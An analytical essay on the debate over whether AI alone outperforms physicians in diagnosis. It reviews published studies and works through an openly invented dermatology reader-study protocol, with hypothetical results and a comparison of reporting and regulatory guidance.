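In August 2026, *JAMA* published an opinion article by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, with Abe Baker-Butler and the investors Neal and Vinod Khosla. In its opening, reproduced in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing guideline-based treatment, and managing chronic disease. They add that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having a physician supervise it will probably make care worse. They base this on a review of studies published since January 2024.

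The American Medical Association (AMA) responded mainly on grounds other than the quality of those studies. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The AMA's framework for the physician's role, released the same week, emphasises human connection, clinical judgment and responsibility for how AI is used. In October, the association added that AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*).

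The objection about artificial test conditions came more directly from the physician Robert Wachter. He accepts that AI will often outperform physicians when it has a curated set of facts, but points out that patients usually don't know which facts matter. In Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, he publishes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, which contains their best case. They cite two kinds of evidence that AI can gather the facts itself:

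1. In a study with patient actors, expert physicians rated Google's AMIE far above physicians at drawing out the patient's complaint (97% favourable ratings against 50%).
2. In the 461 virtual urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai, the AI questioned real patients, and reviewers preferred its advice to the decisions of physicians who had access to it.

They also dismiss an Oxford study in which laypeople got poor results from AI, because the participants were describing an invented patient's symptoms. They argue that someone who really had the worst headache of their life would say so. This is a fair criticism of a simulation, but it also applies to the AMIE study, whose patients were actors.

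The Cedars-Sinai visits are better evidence because the patients were real. But they give little support to the claim that physicians make AI worse, since many of the physicians may never have read its advice. PI-CAI's follow-up work supports that claim better. Saha told UroToday that radiologists in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) did better with the AI than without it, but that the AI alone did best. However, these radiologists were reading scans for a study, and PI-CAI's radiologists did worse in that setting than hospitals did in routine care.

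Any review that pools published comparisons can have the same weakness. If most of those comparisons test physicians without the patient's history, earlier scans or help from colleagues, physicians will look worse than they are, and adding more studies of the same kind will not correct the error. Han and colleagues found a gap large enough to reverse the ranking. But their algorithm is six years old, and PI-CAI's AI equalled routine care with less information than the hospitals had, so current models do not necessarily lose their lead when physicians work under normal conditions.

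The AMA has a strong point that these studies leave out part of care. An AI system may read a prostate scan as well as a hospital does, but accuracy figures don't cover the discussion with the patient about whether he wants a biopsy. This supports keeping a physician for that discussion, but it doesn't show that the physician should also overrule the AI's reading of the scan. Emanuel and his co-authors limit their claim to cognitive tasks, so the two sides disagree less about diagnosis than the headlines suggest.

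The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* quotes a critic who called the article "basically an ad in editorial clothing". The investors' interest is a good reason to check the evidence, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. A more direct test would randomly assign patients in routine care to AI alone or to a physician with AI, and compare the patients' outcomes. It would have to include uncertain cases like those the Cedars-Sinai comparison left out, because an AI working alone would have to decide what to do with them.

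## A worked protocol for image-only and full-history comparisons

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether a multimodal language model diagnoses skin lesions better than dermatologists, both from images alone and with the patient's history. The study described here and its results are invented. It has 240 cases, 24 dermatologists and 1,440 readings, and it tests both the model and the dermatologists under both conditions, a comparison that the PanDerm study left incomplete.

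Before the study starts, the researchers choose the model's accuracy minus the physicians' accuracy, when both have the history, as the main comparison. The other four comparisons are secondary. With five independent tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result in nearly a quarter of such studies.

### Cases, physicians and allocation

The cases are 240 consecutive patients whose lesions the hospitals photographed and then either removed or followed for a year. The cases are unpublished, so the model cannot have memorised them. Before taking the photographs, a nurse asks every patient the same ten questions, such as how long the lesion has been there and whether it has bled. This stops staff from choosing which facts to record with a diagnosis already in mind. The researchers keep the examining dermatologist's first diagnosis from that visit to compare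 the test readings with routine care.

The 24 dermatologists come from other hospitals. Eight have less than 3 years' experience, eight have 3 to 10 years and eight have more than 10. Within each group of eight, the statistician randomly assigns four to see the images alone and four to see the images with the history. If the statistician ignored experience when assigning them, the eight most senior dermatologists would split six to two or more unevenly in about one study in five.

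The statistician divides the cases into 16 packets of 15. In the images-alone group, A1 to A4 are the least experienced physicians, B1 to B4 the middle level and C1 to C4 the most experienced. Each packet goes to the physicians named in its row, its column and its cell:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Packet 1, C1 | Packet 2, C2 | Packet 3, C3 | Packet 4, C4 |
| A2 | Packet 5, C2 | Packet 6, C1 | Packet 7, C4 | Packet 8, C3 |
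| A3 | Packet 9, C3 | Packet 10, C4 | Packet 11, C1 | Packet 12, C2 |
| A4 | Packet 13, C4 | Packet 14, C3 | Packet 15, C2 | Packet 16, C1 |

Packet 7, for example, goes to A2, B3 and C4. Every physician reads four packets, or 60 cases, and each case has one reader from each level. This arrangement is a Latin square, which the FDA suggests as one way to randomise a reader study. Any two physicians from different levels share exactly 15 cases, so analysts can distinguish a weak physician from a hard packet. That was difficult in the Doctorina study, where some blocks had only one physician.

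The history group reads the same 16 packets using a new random square. Physicians in both groups first practise on a few cases from outside the test set, then read one packet per sitting in random order.

### What each group sees and may consult

The images-alone group sees one dermoscopic image and one close-up photograph of each lesion. The history group sees the same two images and the history. Software removes file names and hidden data, which might contain the patient's age or a diagnosis.

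The history contains only what staff had saved before the nurse took the photographs. For a patient photographed at 10:40 on 12 May, the rule works like this:

| Entry | Date on the entry | Saved | In the history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor's referral letter | 28 April | 29 April | Yes, without the suggested diagnosis |
| Answers to the nurse's ten questions | 12 May | 12 May, 10:25 | Yes |
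| Dermatologist's examination note | 12 May | 12 May, 11:30 | No |
| "Melanoma" on the problem list | 12 May | 26 May | No |
| Pathology report | 19 May | 19 May | No |

The researchers delete the family doctor's suggested diagnosis from the history so that the study measures only what the facts add. This leaves the history slightly less complete than the one a dermatologist would normally have.

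All 24 physicians receive the same instructions:

> You may use the textbooks and guidelines in the study software for as long as you like. Do not use web search, a chatbot or anyone else's advice. Give exactly three diagnoses for each case, with the most likely first. If you recognise a patient, press "Known patient" before you answer. After each sitting we will ask what you consulted. Your reply will not affect your payment.

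The model can search only the same textbooks and guidelines. If researchers can switch off the AI-written answers on search pages, they should also allow web search, because the cases are unpublished.

Physicians have no time limit, but the software records how long they take. Researchers seldom report such conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on mostly non-medical benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Of the 49 reports that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution.

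### Who can open which files

| Role | People | May open | May not open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manager | 1 | Everything, including the key to the codes | Nothing is closed, but the manager neither diagnoses nor grades |
| Reference panel | 3 | Images, full record, pathology and follow-up | Answers from physicians or the model |
| Images-alone group | 12 | Images in their own packets | Histories, reference diagnoses, other people's answers |
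| History group | 12 | Images and histories in their own packets | Reference diagnoses, other people's answers |
| Model operator | 1 | Images and histories | Reference diagnoses, physicians' answers |
| Graders | 4 | Reference diagnosis and a list of proposed diagnoses | Images, histories, the source of any diagnosis |
| Statistician | 1 | Coded scores | Which code stands for which group, until the main analysis is complete |

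The three panel members each write down a diagnosis before they discuss the case. If they initially disagreed on 12 of the 240 cases, those cases could shift an accuracy figure by up to 5 percentage points, so the researchers would repeat the analysis without them. The FDA recommends margins of error that account for differences between readers, differences between cases and, where relevant, uncertainty about the correct diagnosis.

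The physicians and the model together produce 3,840 lists of three diagnoses. Graders can assess the individual diagnoses without seeing the lists. Software spells out abbreviations and merges identical diagnoses within each case, so a grader sees "seborrhoeic keratosis" only once per case, however many physicians and model runs proposed it. If each case has ten different diagnoses, there are 2,400 to grade. Two of the four graders judge each one independently, and a third settles any disagreement. Merging also protects the blinding, because a diagnosis that both a physician and the model gave can receive only one grade.

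The software logs every file that anyone opens. The FDA recommends such a log for companies that want to reuse test cases, along with a barrier between the developers and the data, new readers for each study, and a low limit on how often a case is used. The hospitals should follow the same rules if they want to test next year's model on these 240 patients.

### Running the model

The operator runs the model five times per case under each condition, or 2,400 times in all. Every run starts in a fresh session that contains only one case. If the model had already received the patient's history in the same session, its answer from the images would not be image-only. Some products carry memories from one chat to the next, so the operator also has to switch that feature off.

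The researchers use 20 practice cases to choose the prompt and settings, and record them before the model receives any test case. The record includes the exact model version, reasoning effort, degree of randomness, image resolution and access to the textbooks. The two prompts differ only in the sentence that introduces the history. The checklist in *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025) already covers reporting of the model's identity, the prompts and the evaluation settings. This protocol adds the rules on sessions and memory.

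The protocol states in advance that a refusal counts as a wrong answer, because a patient would get no diagnosis from it, and that the operator repeats any run cut off by a lost connection. Since companies can update an online model without notice, the operator completes all runs within a week, alternates between the two conditions, and runs ten practice cases at the beginning and the end to check for changes in the model.

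The model's score for a case is the share of its five runs in which the first diagnosis is correct, so two correct runs out of five score 0.4. Counting only the best run would be like letting a physician answer five times and keeping the best answer. Repeated runs show how consistent the model is, but they are no substitute for more patients, because even 50 runs per case would add little information about how the model would do on other people's lesions.

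The operator also carries out the image checks described earlier, with the history alone and with another patient's images.

### The invented results

Physicians' first diagnosis is correct in 60% of readings with the images alone and 72% with the history. The model's first diagnosis is correct in 70% and 74%, respectively.

| Comparison | Result | Standard error from physicians | Standard error from cases | 95% margin |
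|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's lead on images alone | 10 points | 2.2 | 2.7 | ±7 |
| Model's lead with the history | 2 points | 2.2 | 2.5 | ±7 |
| Physicians' gain from the history | 12 points | 3.1 | 2.1 | ±7 |
| Model's gain from the history | 4 points | 0 | 2.0 | ±4 |
| Physicians' gain minus model's gain | 8 points | 3.1 | 2.9 | ±8 |

The physicians' part of the error comes from the formulas given earlier, again with a standard deviation of 7.6 points for true skill. The cases' part depends on how often physicians and the model fail on the same patients, and its values here are plausible assumptions. The total error is the square root of the sum of the two parts' squares. For the first row, that is √(2.2² + 2.7²) = 3.5, and 1.96 times 3.5 is about 7.

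The 10-point lead on images supports the claim that the model reads these images better than dermatologists who see only the images. The true lead could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The result does not show that the model would beat dermatologists in a clinic, where they would know the patient's history. Anyone who quotes the result should include the words "from images alone".

The model's 2-point lead with the full history, which is the main comparison, is inconclusive. The true difference could be anywhere from 5 points in the physicians' favor to 9 points in the model's. To claim that the two are within 5 points of each other, the researchers would need a range that lies entirely between −5 and 5.

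The physicians' 12-point gain is good evidence that the history helped them, because they were randomly assigned to receive it or not. Some of the gain may reflect that physicians are not used to diagnosing without a history. The two groups contain different physicians, so the result cannot show how many would correct a mistake, or abandon a correct diagnosis, after reading the history.

The model gained 4 points with the history, but the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 8, so this is weak evidence that the history helped. The result applies only to this version of the model with this prompt.

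The 8-point difference between the gains is probably the most interesting result, but it has the widest margin of error. It suggests that a history helps physicians more than it helps the model, though the range extends down to about zero. The model had less room to improve, but this does not explain the difference, because its errors also fell by a smaller proportion. With the history, physicians avoided 12 of their 40 errors per 100 readings (30%), while the model avoided 4 of its 30 (13%).

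The researchers could have foreseen this problem, because only about half of studies this size would find a true difference of 8 points statistically significant. Raising that chance to 80% would require a true difference of about 12 points or a more precise design.

### When the same physicians should work in both conditions

The more precise design uses each physician twice. The researchers should decide between the designs before they recruit anyone, using this rule:

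1. Use separate groups if at least 12 physicians are available for each condition and the expected margin on their gain is smaller than the smallest gain that would matter.
2. Otherwise, have the same physicians work in both conditions. They always diagnose from the images first, and the software locks that answer before it shows the history.

This order needs no washout. If the history has to come first for some reason, different physicians should read the images alone.

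Using the same physicians in both conditions is most useful when very few people have the necessary skill. Suppose a study of rare eye tumours can find only ten specialists. If they are split into two groups of five, differences in skill alone would put a margin of about 9 points on either side of the estimated gain, and the study would probably waste their time. If all ten work in both conditions, each specialist's average skill cancels out. Differences in how much they gain would then put a margin of about 2.5 points on either side, assuming their true gains have a standard deviation of 4 points.

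Even the dermatology study would benefit from this design. Twelve dermatologists, half as many as before, would produce the same 1,440 readings if each read 60 cases twice. The margin of error on the difference between the gains would fall from 8 points to about 6, so an 8-point difference would be clearly above zero. The researchers could also see which diagnoses each dermatologist changed.

The main drawback is that physicians get a second look at the images along with the history. The FDA describes a precaution for studies of computer aids, in which a random fraction of cases never show the aid and readers learn this only after giving their first answer. The dermatology study could adapt this by showing the images again without the history for 12 of each physician's 60 cases. Any improvement on those cases would come from the second look alone. Twelve physicians would provide 144 such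 readings, enough to detect a large effect but not one of 2 or 3 points.

### How the protocol compares with published guidance

Most published guidance on such studies has a different purpose. Sounderajah and colleagues wrote STARD-AI to improve how researchers report diagnostic accuracy studies, not to prescribe a design. The FDA's 2022 guidance covers design, but mainly for comparisons of readers with and without detection software, and it excludes products intended for diagnosis. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, and it includes rules on human baselines.

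The FDA is the most demanding about the choice of readers. It wants readers who represent the product's intended users, and it asks companies to justify how many they recruit. It warns that a few readers from the same clinic may not represent everyone else, but it sets no minimum number. Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* report the number of participants, their qualifications and the recruitment method. STARD-AI builds on *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), an older list of 30 items. That list has no separate item on the number or experience of readers, but it calls for enough detail about the test for others to repeat it.

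The guidance is weaker on what information readers should have. Bossuyt and colleagues ask authors to state whether readers had clinical information, but they don't require physicians and a model to have the same information. The PanDerm study could fully meet this reporting requirement despite its unequal comparison. The FDA wants readers to work the same way with and without the software, and much as they would in clinical practice, but it doesn't specify whether they should have the history. *STREAM (ChemBio)* comes closest to the four-cell comparison, because it requires developers to report which resources people could use and any differences between the human test and the AI test.

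STARD-AI keeps the core of the older list. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it adds recommendations on where the data came from, how people labelled them and whether researchers tested the system on outside data. These additions would help a reader of the dermatology study judge the reference panel's work. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists a lack of detailed instructions for authors among the guideline's limitations.

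In its guidance, the FDA does not ask whether graders knew the source of each answer, which matters much more when one source is a model. It does ask how many graders there were, how experienced they were and what instructions they had, and it keeps panel members from serving as readers. Reviewers use a tool called QUADAS-C to judge the risk of bias in published comparisons, including those of models with clinicians, as *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains. They check whether the model and the clinicians assessed the same patients or patients were randomly assigned between them, and whether those interpreting one test were blind to the results of the other. QUADAS-C does not assess whether the results apply in practice, so a well-run image-only comparison could be judged to have a low risk of bias.

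In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance, though the FDA may eventually say more about language models. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the proposed tests include repeated runs and changes in the order of the inputs. Graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer, even if the grader is a language model. The FDA asks for advice on sample sizes, and Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not discuss how companies should develop the requirements on which their pass marks would depend. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments.

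The FDA also has to decide which physicians a model should match. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possibilities from the paper, a typical clinician or the consensus of a qualified panel, and notes that the choice between generalists and specialists is also open. In the invented study, using a panel instead of a typical clinician could reverse the ranking. A typical physician with the history is right 72% of the time, 2 points below the model. If three such physicians made independent errors, at least two of them would be right in about 81% of cases, 7 points above the model. Real physicians tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the true figure would be lower. Three physicians have already read every case, so the researchers can calculate it without collecting more readings.
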